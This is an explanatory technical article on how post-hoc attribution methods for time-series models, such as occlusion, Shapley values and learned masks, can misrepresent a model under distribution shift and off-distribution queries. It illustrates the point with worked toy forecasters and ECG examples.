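# Why post-hoc explanations of black-box time-series models can fail under distribution shift

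## Time-series attributions and the two ways an input can leave the training distribution

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as the voltage across a patient's chest or the hourly load on a power grid. People who use neural networks to classify or forecast such series often want to know which part of a series led to a given answer. Post-hoc explanation methods estimate how much each measurement contributed to a prediction, without changing the trained model. The estimate can be wrong when the model receives series unlike its training data, either because the world has changed or because the explanation method itself generates unusual series and feeds them to the model.

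The model *f* takes a grid of numbers with T time steps and D channels, where a channel is one measured quantity, such as one lead of an electrocardiogram (ECG). It outputs a class probability, such as 97% for atrial fibrillation, or a forecast of the next values. The model is a black box if the explainer can query it (put in a series and read the output) but does not interpret its inner workings directly. Some explanation methods also need the model's gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input value changes.

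An attribution assigns each time step and channel a score meant to measure that value's contribution to the prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish this narrow task from causal analysis, which estimates the effect of an outside intervention on a feature. Most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference distribution. They support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions.

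### What a user does with a heat map

A ten-second ECG with eight leads, sampled 500 times a second, has 40,000 values, and its attribution gives each value a score. Software usually draws these scores as colours over the trace. Each normal heartbeat has a small bump (the P wave), a sharp spike (the QRS complex) and a broader bump (the T wave). In first-degree atrioventricular block, the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the spike, is too long. If *f* predicts this condition, a cardiologist would hope to see high scores in that interval.

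*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of check as one common use of ECG heat maps. Another is the search for new features in poorly understood diseases. A researcher looking for unknown features has little protection against a wrong map, because there is no known answer to compare it with, as there is when a cardiologist looks for the PR interval. Even if the map is correct, colour on the T wave could point to its height, its shape or the length of the interval that it closes.

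Heat maps can also change what people think of a model. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) showed two practising physicians the maps of a network that predicts a patient's sex from an ECG. The physicians expected the same part of each QRS complex to be highlighted, but mostly it was not. Neither could link the colours to a consistent waveform, and their confidence in the network fell. Two readers and one explanation method are weak evidence about heat maps in general, but the study illustrates the stakes.

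In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) explain a 24-hour forecast made from 48 hours of electricity data. Integrated gradients, a standard gradient method, spread importance over many past hours, while their own method picked out a few stretches. They consider the narrower map more faithful. It is easier to read, but the forecasting model may really use many past hours, in which case the broad map would be right.

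### How methods arrive at the scores

Perturbation methods alter the input and record how the output changes. They need a mask, an array that marks which points of the series to keep and which to replace, and a baseline, the reference value or series that represents missing information. Sarpong and Commey list the usual baselines: zero, the population mean, a sample from the training data, or a structured reference such as a blurred copy. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents masking as multiplying the series by a grid of zeros and ones, which sets every removed point to zero. Dynamask, the method in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021), can instead replace a point using values from the same channel at neighbouring times.

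Gradient methods differentiate the output with respect to each input value. The simplest take the derivative at the series itself. Integrated gradients accumulates derivatives along a straight path from the baseline to the series.

Surrogate methods fit a simpler or more tractable model to imitate *f*, then explain that model instead of *f*. LIME fits a surrogate around a single input. TimeX fits one for a whole dataset, and *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) describes it as a surrogate trained for consistency with the original model's behaviour.

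These families overlap. KernelSHAP, for instance, evaluates *f* on altered inputs and then fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs.

### Training support and deployment shift

Every possible grid of T × D numbers can be treated as a point in a space. Nearly all of these points are noise, and real heart traces fill only a thin region. The training support is the region where the training data lie, and the data constrained what *f* computes there. *f* still returns answers for inputs outside the support, often with high confidence, but those answers were never checked against data during training.

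Deployment shift is a change in the real data that reach the model after training. Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series*, divide it into covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between inputs and target stays the same, and concept drift (which they call "concept shift"), where that relation changes. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) traces covariate shift to causes such as sensor replacement, recalibration and the seasons, and concept drift to outside interventions and regime changes. Real cases mix the two. For example, *ADAPTOOD* (2026), on ECG models, describes a gradual drift in which traces and diagnoses change together as public health and medical practice evolve.

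Neither kind of shift has to put a series outside the training support. If a clinic starts to see more elderly patients, the mix of traces changes, but each trace may still resemble some in the training data. Concept drift can happen without any change in the distribution of inputs.

In a time series, shift takes several recognisable forms. *Baseline Drift Tolerant Signal Encoding for ECG Classification with Deep Learning* (2024) imitates three of them on heart traces:

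- a change of level, in which the resting line of the trace jumps by about the height of a QRS complex;
- a change of scale, and so of variance, in which the recorder's gain triples;
- a slow wander of the resting line, about one cycle every two seconds.

(The "baseline" in that title is the resting line, not the reference value of an attribution method.) Over months, a lasting trend matters more than baseline wander. *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that a sudden change in the average can indicate a broken sensor, while a slow change more likely comes from a sensor that is wearing out.

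Other changes barely show in the average. A seasonal cycle may grow stronger or change frequency. The persistence of a series, meaning how strongly each value depends on the one before, may also change. *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) raises a persistence parameter from 0.6 to 1.1 in artificial series, which makes them diverge from their mean instead of returning to it. Sampling also varies, and *Domain Generalization under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series* (2026) finds that the hospitals in one large intensive-care dataset record the same quantities at very different rates.

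A new sensor can bring several of these changes at once. *An integrated algorithm for single lead electrocardiogram signal analysis using deep learning* reports a network that was trained on recordings from clinical ECG machines and then classified recordings from a smart device. Accuracy was only 40–45% on leads I and III. The device sampled at 300 Hz, while the clinical data was sampled at 100 or 500 Hz. Its recordings also differed in amplitude and length, and some waves were inverted. Because these differences occurred together, we can't determine from this result which of them reduced accuracy.

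### Series that no sensor recorded

Suppose instead that the hospital, the machine and the patients are the same, and today's ECG lies well inside the training support. To explain the prediction, a perturbation method produces hundreds of copies of the trace with pieces missing and runs *f* on each. Many of these copies are off-distribution queries, meaning altered series that the explanation method itself creates and that lie outside the training support. Zheng and colleagues object to masking mainly because the classifier's outputs on such series are unreliable and the scores depend on those outputs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) raised the same problem for text, where researchers delete words or replace them with a fixed filler.

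Changing individual values is especially likely to move a time series outside the training distribution, because neighbouring values depend strongly on one another. In an ECG sampled 500 times a second, adjacent values are two milliseconds apart and seldom differ by much. Setting one of them to zero at the top of the QRS spike creates a notch that no heart produces. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) illustrates the problem with two time steps. If the second value is always a fixed multiple of the first, every unmodified series lies on a line in the plane, and changing only one value moves the series off that line. Real series are noisier, so the line becomes a narrow band, but a large enough change to one value still moves the series outside it.

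Channels constrain each other too. In a twelve-lead ECG, lead III equals lead II minus lead I, so changing lead I alone produces a recording that the standard leads could not have made.

Removing whole stretches instead of single points only partly helps. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *SHAPEX* that changing single time steps breaks up local dependence, but they also note that filling a longer stretch with zeros or the average often leaves abrupt jumps at its edges. Conditional replacement instead fills the removed points with values that are plausible given the remaining points. Sarpong and Commey point out that filling from a general reference and filling conditionally agree only when the features are independent. Features in a time series rarely are, so the choice of filling can change the attribution.

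Gradient methods also depend on the model's behaviour outside the training distribution, even though they do not mask the input. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients evaluates the model on scaled-down copies of the input, such as a heart trace at half its height. Even a plain derivative measures the effect of changing one value while its neighbours stay fixed, which rarely happens in real series.

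Off-distribution queries and deployment shift call for different remedies. When only the explainer's queries are off-distribution, the original series is ordinary and the prediction may be good, so a better explainer could solve the problem. Under deployment shift, the prediction itself may be wrong before any explainer runs. Both problems can also occur together. For example, if a new sensor reads at a different level from the old one, an explainer that replaces part of the new sensor's trace with the old sensor's average adds an artificial jump to a series that was already outside the training distribution.

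### Three faults that look alike on the screen

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the black-box model computes, whether or not the model is right. A faithful attribution for a bad model should therefore show the model's bad reasons. Oublal and colleagues make faithfulness testable by asking whether one can predict the model's output from the explanation.

An attribution map can misrepresent the model. Suppose *f* diagnoses heart block from the PR interval, and the explainer blanks out part of the T wave. This creates an abrupt jump in the trace, which changes *f*'s output, so the map marks the T wave as important. The explanation is false even though the prediction was sound. Relying on such a map could lead a developer to change a sound network, a regulator to approve an unsound one, or a researcher to announce a T-wave marker that does not exist. Users may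 also abandon a good model because its explanations look wrong. Storås and colleagues thought that their physicians' poor impression of the heat maps most likely came from the explanation method and not from the network.

A different problem arises when the attribution is accurate but the model is extrapolating. For example, a watch records a wave upside down, *f* wrongly predicts disease because of it, and the map correctly highlights that wave. The prediction puts the patient at risk, along with the doctor who acts on it. The map may add to the risk, because highlighting a recognisable wave makes the prediction look justified. Making the map more faithful will not help, because it already shows correctly which part of the input *f* relied on.

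Finally, an attribution can be right when it is computed and later go out of date. A grid operator might drop a sensor because it came last in a two-year-old ranking of a load forecaster's inputs, although customers have since changed when they use power or an engineer has retrained the model. Such errors harm people who rely on stored explanations, such as auditors and maintenance staff. Retraining alone can make an attribution out of date, even if the data stay the same. Arends and colleagues trained each of their nine ECG classifiers ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Maps of the same ECGs, made by the same method, had an average correlation of only 0.52 across these runs, from 0.29 for the least consistent method to 0.82 for the most. Some of this disagreement may come from instability in the methods and some from real differences between networks that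 perform equally well, but in both cases a map of the old network is weak evidence about the retrained one.

The faults can occur together, and the heat map looks much the same in every case. Telling them apart requires checking separately whether the map describes *f*, whether *f* can be trusted on this series, and whether the model and data are still the ones the map was made for.

### Two common yardsticks

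Researchers often grade attributions by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. They mark the points known to matter and rank all points from highest to lowest attribution score. At each position in the ranking, they compute precision, the share of points so far that are marked, and recall, the share of all marked points found so far. AUPRC summarizes precision and recall over the whole ranking in one number. It is 1 if every marked point ranks above every unmarked one, and roughly the share of points that are marked if the order is random. Papers also use AUPRC to grade classifiers, as Arends and colleagues do, but that is unrelated to its use for attributions.

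AUPRC measures faithfulness only to the extent that the model uses the points marked as important. For ECGs, Oublal et al. and Huang et al. both mark the QRS complex as the correct answer because it matters clinically for arrhythmia. But if a network has learned to react to electrical noise between beats, a faithful map would highlight that noise and get a low score.

The other kind of metric is a distance between datasets, which measures how far a collection of altered series lies from the training data as a group. Oublal and colleagues report three such metrics. KDE likelihood estimates a smooth probability density from known series and computes how likely the altered ones are under it. KL divergence compares the probability distributions of the two collections. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, compares the averages of many features across the two collections. A high likelihood, or a low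 value of the other two, means that the altered series resemble real ones, but not that the explanation is correct. An explainer that ignored its input and returned random series from the training set would do very well on all three.

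## Why training data do not settle what an explanation will say

Training selects a model by its errors on the training series. Two models that give the same output on every series in the training support have the same training error, and the same error on held-out series from the same source. They may still give different outputs on other inputs. An explanation method that queries the models on those inputs can explain them differently, even though their predictions never differ on real data from that source.

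### Three models that agree on all the data

Suppose a forecaster receives two past values of a series, x1 and then x2, and predicts the next one. In the training data both values lie between 8 and 12 and differ by at most 1, so the training support is a narrow diagonal band in the plane. Take three models:

- The plain model, H = x2, repeats the latest value.
- The jump model, F = x2 + 2 max(0, x2 − x1 − 1), adds something extra if the series has just risen by more than 1.
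- The level model, G = x2 + 3 max(0, 8 − x1), adds something extra if the earlier value is below 8.

The expression max(0, z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. In the training data x2 − x1 never exceeds 1, so the extra term in F is always zero. Likewise x1 never falls below 8, so the extra term in G is always zero. All three models therefore predict x2 on every training series, and all three predict 10 for the series (10, 10). Elsewhere they can part company:

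| Input (x1, x2) | Departure from the training data | Plain model H | Jump model F | Level model G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | none | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (0, 10) | x1 too low, rise too large | 10 | 28 | 34 |
| (10, 0) | x2 too low, fall too large | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | both values too low | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| (6, 6) | both values too low | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Replacing x1 with zero, a common way to "remove" it, leaves the plain model's forecast at 10 but raises the jump model's by 18 and the level model's by 24. Anyone who measures importance by this change will conclude that x1 is irrelevant to the plain model and very important to the other two, even though x1 makes no difference to any of them on real data.

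Models can still agree outside the support of the training data, as they do at (10, 0). At (0, 0) and (6, 6) the series is flat, which is not unusual, so the jump model behaves like the plain one and only the level model differs. The queries where a model departs from the plain one depend on the kind of model, which a user with a black box doesn't know in advance.

F and G are less contrived than they may look, because max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, a standard component of neural networks. Each extra term amounts to one hidden unit that outputs zero on all the training data. Gradient descent changes a weight according to its effect on the training error, and the weights of such a unit have no effect on that error. The data therefore do not change the 2 in F or the 3 in G while these units output zero. If a unit has output zero since training began, its number stays at its random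 starting value unless something other than the data changes it.

### What the argument assumes and where it stops

Collecting more data from the same source will not determine the explanation if three premises hold. First, training and testing compare models only on the training support. Second, some candidate models agree on that support but differ outside it. Third, the explanation depends on model outputs outside the support.

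This is slightly idealised because real datasets are finite, so two models can also differ in the gaps between training points. Held-out data can reveal those differences, but no held-out series from the same source will activate the extra term in F.

The argument does not apply to an explanation that uses only outputs inside the support. At the point (10, 10), a small change to either value stays within the band, so all three models have the same slopes there. But if x2 always equals x1 exactly, changing only one value leaves the support. Then a model that returns x1, a model that returns x2 and a model that returns their average all fit the data equally well, and their slopes differ even at the training points.

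Smoothness limits how much two models that agree on the support can differ outside it. None of the three models here changes its output by more than 4 per unit of distance. Any two of them have the same value at the nearest point of the support, and each can move away from that value by at most 4 times the distance, so they can differ by at most 8 times the distance. The point (6, 6) is about 2.8 units from the support, which allows a gap of about 23. The point (0, 10) is about 8.1 units away, which allows a gap of about 64. The largest gaps in the table are 6 and 24, well within these limits. Smoothness therefore gives a useful guarantee close to the data but a weak one at the distances that zero replacement often creates.

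Architecture can constrain the model further. Only H is linear, so a designer who allows only linear models will get H, and the data will then determine its output for every input. Regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, also favours H. A penalty on large weights shrinks the 2 and the 3 towards zero, because the extra terms increase the penalty without reducing the error. But the architecture and the penalty are the designer's choices, and another team with the same data could reasonably choose differently and get a model that extrapolates differently.

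### What happens when features are shuffled

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) is the best-known demonstration in trained models, though it concerns ordinary tables of data. It examines permutation importance, which scores a feature for a whole dataset instead of a single prediction. The method shuffles one feature's values between rows and measures how much the model's average error rises. Shuffling keeps the feature within its observed range but breaks its relation to the other features. In the two-value example, it could pair x1 = 8 with x2 = 12, where F predicts 18 while H and G predict 12. It would never set x1 below 8, so it would reveal the jump model's extra term but not the level model's.

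Their simulation had ten features, each between 0 and 1. The target was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features all had weight 1, so a sensible method should rank them about equally. The researchers then made the first two strongly correlated. In random forests and neural networks, permutation importance rose for both of them, although their weights had not changed.

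This inflation does not arise in a linear model fitted by least squares. Hooker and his co-authors prove that the expected score for such a model depends only on the feature's fitted coefficient and spread, not on its correlation with other features. This fits the argument above, because a linear model keeps the same slopes where there are no data.

To find the cause, they used just two correlated features and a target equal to the first plus noise, so the second had no effect of its own. They trained 100 random forests, which average many decision trees. Each tree divides the plane into rectangles and predicts the average target of the training points in each. Shuffling usually moves a point off the diagonal where the data lie, into a rectangle that must extend far to include any training points. Some trees then predict from points with a similar first value and others from points with a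 similar second value, so the second feature appears to matter.

Neural networks also extrapolated poorly, but their errors varied from network to network, whereas the forests erred in a consistent direction. Across 100 networks with 20 hidden units each, the standard deviation of the predictions grew sharply away from the data. These fluctuations raise the error on shuffled rows, and the method counts the increase as importance. The difference between the forests and the networks shows that architecture can strongly affect extrapolation without making it trustworthy.

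Hooker, Mentch and Zhou also ranked 14 features of a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when they shuffled it, trained a new forest and measured the loss of accuracy. Extrapolation may explain part of this difference, but a new forest can also recover much of the lost information from other features that vary with temperature. Retraining therefore shows how much the learning procedure depends on a feature, rather than how the original forest used it.

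SHAP, a widely used method, averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue that SHAP has the same problem because it combines feature values without checking whether they occur together. They knew of no earlier systematic study of how strongly this problem affects SHAP.

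Borgonovo and colleagues even include accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which were designed to reduce extrapolation, in their list of affected methods. That seems too sweeping. An ALE plot divides a feature's range into narrow intervals and moves each value only to the ends of its own interval. As Borgonovo and colleagues point out, with K equal intervals on a range from 0 to 1, no query lies more than 1/K from a real data point. By the smoothness limit above, two models that agree on the data could differ by at most 8/K at any query. ALE plots still extrapolate, but far less than methods that shuffle values freely.

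### Answers that no training example shaped

The other general statement of the problem comes from work on language. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal begin by arguing that, for a single trained model, there is no ambiguity about why confidence falls after a deletion, because someone replaced the features and the output changed. They are answering critics who often say that nobody can tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused the fall. They reply that asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

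They suggest that people expect an explanation to reflect how the model learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision. An explanation that also depends on the random seed, or on settings that nobody meant to influence it, conveys something else. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

They illustrate this with a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a method replaces the word with a placeholder that stands for a hidden word and compares the two outputs. Every explanation therefore uses the model's output for the placeholder alone. The placeholder never appeared in the sentiment data, so the model could not have learned from those data what to output for it. That output depends largely on other things, such as the model's state before this training and the training settings.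 The training data likewise do not settle what F and G forecast at (0, 10).

Hase and colleagues then tested a remedy they call Counterfactual Training. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label but with most of its words hidden at random. They compared the resulting models with normally trained ones, using ten random seeds for each. Accuracy on partly hidden texts improved by up to 22.9 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

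The two kinds of model performed almost equally well on real text, but their explanations scored very differently. One metric, comprehensiveness, measures how far the model's confidence falls when someone removes the words an explanation marks as important. When the researchers picked the best of many random explanations, this score was up to 24 points lower for the models with the extra training. They think the metric is easier to satisfy on unfamiliar inputs, because it is easier to find a deletion that sends the confidence to 0 or 1. The extra training also teaches a model to keep its answer when words are missing, which would lower the score too. Either way, changing how the models handled altered texts affected the score far more than it affected accuracy on real text.

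This is good evidence that explanations depend on model behaviour that barely affects ordinary test accuracy. It is weaker evidence about random seeds, since the comparison is between two kinds of training. The researchers cannot guarantee that their training removes the influence of the seed. Their method also does not help someone who must explain a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model.

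Evidence from time series also supports this, but less directly. When Arends and colleagues retrained their ECG networks, the heat maps changed. The networks may have behaved differently outside the range of the training data, where training does not constrain them, or they may have used different parts of a real heartbeat.

Some explainers for time series add a further risk because they search for a mask. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for a small set of points that keeps the model's output close to the original when other values replace the rest. The choice of mask therefore depends on the model's output on altered series. With thousands of possible masks to try, the search may well settle on one that works because of a quirk in the model's behavior outside the support of the training data.

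### The objection that the explanation is still true of the model

One might reply that the explanation is still true of the jump model, and that the plain model is a different function, so its explanation can differ. The jump model's value at (0, 10) is 28, so replacing x1 with zero does raise its forecast by 18.

Much of this is right. Hase, Xie and Bansal accept that the replacement caused the change in output. Sometimes this change is exactly what the user needs to know. An engineer who worries that a sensor will fail and report zero should query the model at (0, 10), and should be alarmed by a forecast of 28. Unusual queries can also reveal whether a model depends on a feature at all. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that one importance index based on free shuffling is zero if and only if the model does not depend on that feature. (The result covers only the combinations that shuffling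 can produce, which is why the level model would slip through.)

But most people who ask for an attribution want to know what in this series led the model to forecast 10. For the jump model at (10, 10), the answer is the latest value. The first value would matter if the series had risen by more than 1, but it had not risen at all, and no training series rose that much. The figure of 18 correctly describes what the model would do if x1 were zero, but it is a mistake to present it as the contribution of x1 to today's forecast.

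A software auditor might reasonably want to know that the jump model contains a term in x1, even if that term has never been active. That auditor should ask for a description of how the model behaves across a stated range of inputs, including inputs that no sensor has recorded. A heat map over one ordinary series does not provide this, because its single score for x1 does not show whether the score reflects something the model learned from data or a weight that training never adjusted.

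## Methods that remove or replace parts of the series

The jump model's forecast of 28 came from a single altered series. Perturbation methods create hundreds or thousands of such series for each explanation. The methods differ in which values they remove together and what they replace them with, and both choices affect how far the altered series are from the training data.

### Occlusion

Occlusion, also called feature ablation, replaces one value in the series with the baseline and records how the output of *f* changes. It then restores that value and moves to the next. A series with T time steps and D channels therefore needs T × D altered copies. Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, explain forecasts of electricity use made from 96 hours of five inputs, which requires 480 altered copies per forecast. The ten-second ECG with eight leads would require 40,000, so explainers often replace whole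 windows instead.

Suppose the jump model's input is (10, 10) and each value's score is the original forecast minus the forecast after that value is set to a baseline of zero. Setting x1 to zero raises the forecast by 18, as before, so x1 scores −18. Setting x2 to zero lowers the forecast from 10 to 0, so x2 scores 10. A heat map would show x1 as the stronger influence, even though the model ignores x1 on all its training data.

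The training mean is an ordinary fill value, but using it can still create pairs unlike any in the training data. Suppose the mean is 10 for both values. At (10, 10), the replacement changes nothing, so both scores are zero for any model. At (12, 12), replacing x1 gives (10, 12), where the jump model forecasts 14 instead of 12, so x1 scores −2. Replacing x2 gives (12, 10) and a forecast of 10, so x2 scores 2. The training data contain no pair whose values differ by 2. The plain model gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 2 at (12, 12).

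Islam and Fox extend occlusion by also replacing all the channels at one time step together, which adds 96 queries in the electricity example. They then multiply the effect of each value by the effect of its whole time step. If the model extrapolates badly on either kind of altered series, the error affects the product.

### Shapley values

Occlusion underrates duplicated information. If two channels carry the same signal, removing either one changes little, because the other still supplies it. Shapley values address this by removing values in many combinations. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a time series the players can be the individual values, and a coalition S is a set of values that stay as they are while the baseline replaces all the others. Write v(S) for the output of *f* on that partly replaced series. With n values in total,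 the score of value i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of values in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the values in S come before i in a random order. The score is therefore the average change in output when one starts from a fully replaced series, restores the values in random order and reaches i.

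Two values can be restored in only two orders. For the jump model at (10, 10) with zero fill, both orders start at (0, 0), where the forecast is 0. Restoring x1 first leaves the forecast at 0, and restoring x2 then raises it to 10. Restoring x2 first raises the forecast to 28, and restoring x1 then lowers it to 10. The score for x1 is therefore the average of 0 and −18, or −9, and the score for x2 is the average of 10 and 28, or 19. Shapley scores always add up to the difference between the original output and the fully replaced one, which here is 10. The plain model's scores, 0 and 10, have the same total, so a correct total is not evidence that the scores divide it correctly between x1 and x2. At (12, 12) with mean fill, the jump model's scores are −1 and 3, compared with 0 and 2 for the plain model.

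*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) uses individual values as players in forecasting. One of its datasets has 14 weather channels over 24 hours, which makes 336 values and 2^336 coalitions. That is too many to evaluate, so the method samples random orders in which to restore the values. Each order needs 337 queries, one for the fully replaced series and one after each restoration. By default, the method draws 32 orders and also runs each in reverse, for a total of about 21,600 queries per window. Halfway through a typical order, the series switches irregularly between real measurements and training means, a pattern that no weather station's record would show.

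For a linear forecaster, they prove that a single order and its reverse give the exact scores. For other models, sampling leaves some error. In eight of their nine combinations of dataset and model, the error at the default budget was below 5%, measured against a much larger sample. For a Transformer on exchange rates it was 36%, so a map for that model could change noticeably between runs even with the same fill.

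TempShap also differs from most Shapley methods in that it explains the forecast's accuracy. Its v(S) is the negative squared error of the forecast, so a positive score means that a value made the forecast more accurate. The method can therefore run only once the true outcome is known.

Zhao and colleagues tested duplicated inputs with a task in which two channels were equally noisy copies of the signal that drove the target. They measured how much accuracy fell when both copies were removed together, then what share of that loss each method attributed to the pair. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, occlusion attributed 50% of the loss to the pair and Shapley values attributed 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the shares were 84% and 72%, but they varied too much between runs to distinguish the two methods.

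This is an advantage of Shapley values, but it depends on how the players are defined. When the researchers used whole channels as players and solved the game exactly, the pair received 347% of its joint value. They note that the coalitions differ and that removing a channel's entire history while keeping its near copy pushes the input far from the data. The more closely two channels duplicate each other, the more occlusion misses and the less realistic a series with only one of them becomes.

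### Learned masks

Dynamask searches for one good mask per series instead of trying many fixed or random ones. Each mask entry m lies between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the original value, 0 replaces it, and anything in between blends the two. In one version, the altered value is m × (original value) + (1 − m) × (moving average of the same channel). Another version blurs the channel more strongly as m falls.

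The search minimises a sum of penalties. One penalty measures the change in output, as the squared difference between the two forecasts or the cross-entropy between the two sets of class probabilities. A mask full of ones would leave the output unchanged, so an area penalty pushes a chosen fraction of the entries towards 1 and the rest towards 0. It sorts the entries from smallest to largest and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* uses this instead of a simple penalty on the size of the entries, because changing the strength of the simple penalty makes masks hard to compare. Another penalty discourages entries that jump between neighbouring time steps.

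Each step of the search feeds one altered series to *f* and uses the gradients of *f* to adjust the mask. The search therefore queries *f* once per step for each area that the user tries. For hospital records, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* runs the search at four sparsity levels from 10% to 50% and keeps the mask with the lowest prediction error. Two of its five networks convert each measurement into one of a fixed set of codes. A half-masked measurement matches none of these codes, so during the search these two networks receive inputs that no hospital record could produce.

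The jump model shows how the search can go wrong. Suppose the mask must keep one of the two values at (10, 10) and set the other to zero. Keeping x2 gives a forecast of 28 and a squared error of 324, while keeping x1 gives a forecast of 0 and a squared error of 100. The search therefore keeps x1, even though x1 does not affect the model's forecasts on its training data. Replacing the masked value with a moving average instead of zero causes a different failure. The series is flat, so the average is also 10 and every mask leaves the series unchanged. The error is then the same whichever value the mask keeps, so the search cannot use it to choose between them.

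Instead of using a fixed fill, Extrmask (2023) uses a neural network to learn the replacement values along with the mask, as described in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026). The objective again rewards masks that hide much of the series without changing the output. The network also needs a constraint, such as a penalty that pulls its replacement values towards zero. Otherwise it could copy the hidden values back into the gaps, and a mask that kept none of the series would preserve the prediction perfectly. Replacements that leave the output of *f* unchanged can still be unrealistic, a problem that methods for generating plausible values aim to solve.

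Learned masks have done poorly in two recent comparisons. Islam and Fox ranked 11 methods on electricity use, road traffic and hospital mortality, with five models of different designs. They masked either the 5–15% of values with the highest scores or everything else, and measured the change in output. Occlusion ranked second on all three datasets, behind their own extension of it. Of the learned masks, Extrmask ranked between eighth and tenth, and Dynamask ranked last each time. This way of scoring may favour occlusion, which also ranks values by masking them.

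The hospital-record comparison instead replaced each removed measurement with the patient's nearest earlier or later reading of the same kind. Across five networks, Dynamask's average effect on the prediction was 0.012 to 0.034, compared with 0.002 to 0.007 for random scores and 0.031 to 0.067 for integrated gradients. Dynamask's weakness thus appears with more than one way of filling in removed values, although adapting it to irregular records required changes that may have worsened its results.

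### What each fixed fill breaks

| Fill | What it preserves | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing of the removed stretch | Creates steps at the edges; may be impossible in the original units |
| Training mean | The channel's usual level | Creates steps when the series is far from its mean; removes all variation |
| Random noise | Level and spread, if chosen to match | Removes the dependence between neighbours; adds high frequencies |
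| Blurring or moving average | Level and slow trend | Removes sharp features; hardly changes flat stretches |
| Segment from another series | Realistic values and persistence inside the segment | Creates steps at the joins; may not fit the season, heartbeat or other channels |

Zero and the mean are often the same value, because many pipelines rescale each channel to have a mean of zero. In the original units, they can differ greatly. One channel in TempShap's weather data is a temperature in kelvin, where zero would mean absolute zero.

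Both fills leave a flat stretch, and the steps at its edges add high frequencies that were not in the original. A classifier that uses fast oscillations may react to these steps, and the map will then mark whatever the fill replaced as important.

Replacing a stretch of the series with noise avoids making it flat, but noise with the same average and spread can still vary much more from one value to the next than the original did. For example, if a channel has a standard deviation of 1 and neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.98, the differences between neighbours have a standard deviation of 0.2. Independent noise with the same spread raises this to about 1.4 within the replaced stretch, seven times as large.

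Blurring makes smaller steps, but it removes less of the original signal. A five-point moving average still contains a fifth of the value it replaces, and the other four points often reveal most of the rest. Blurring also barely changes the general level of a series, so if a model relies on that level, the attribution will understate its importance. Blurring can still produce an unrealistic series, such as an ECG with a low, wide QRS complex.

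A replacement segment from another patient looks natural but may start halfway through a heartbeat. It may also carry signs of another disease, so the output can change because of what the segment adds. Swapping lead I alone breaks its fixed relation to leads II and III, while swapping all the leads together preserves that relation but can't score each lead separately. Averaging over many donor segments makes the score depend less on any one of them, but every modified recording in the average can still be physically impossible.

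A score can also change with the fill even when the model extrapolates well. At (12, 12), x2's score for the plain model is 12 with zero fill and 2 with mean fill. Both are correct, because the first compares the series with zero and the second compares it with a typical value. Zhao and colleagues give the formula for a linear forecaster: the Shapley score of a value is its weight times the difference between the value and the baseline. A disagreement between two fills therefore doesn't prove that either map misrepresents the model. The jump model's −2 for x1 at (12, 12), by contrast, comes from a pair of values that the data rule out.

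### When the model rescales its own input

Many forecasting networks first subtract the mean of the input window and divide by its standard deviation. This helps them handle series at different levels, but replacing a few values also changes all the other values that the later layers receive.

Suppose a network rescales each window by its mean and standard deviation, and a window has 100 values with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. An explainer sets ten typical values to zero, which lowers the mean to 9 and raises the standard deviation to about 3.15. After rescaling, an untouched value of 11 changes from 1 to about 0.64, and an untouched value of 9 changes from −1 to 0. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.64, so the part of the window that was supposed to be preserved is flattened. The explainer attributes the resulting change in output to the ten replaced values, although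 some of it comes from the other ninety.

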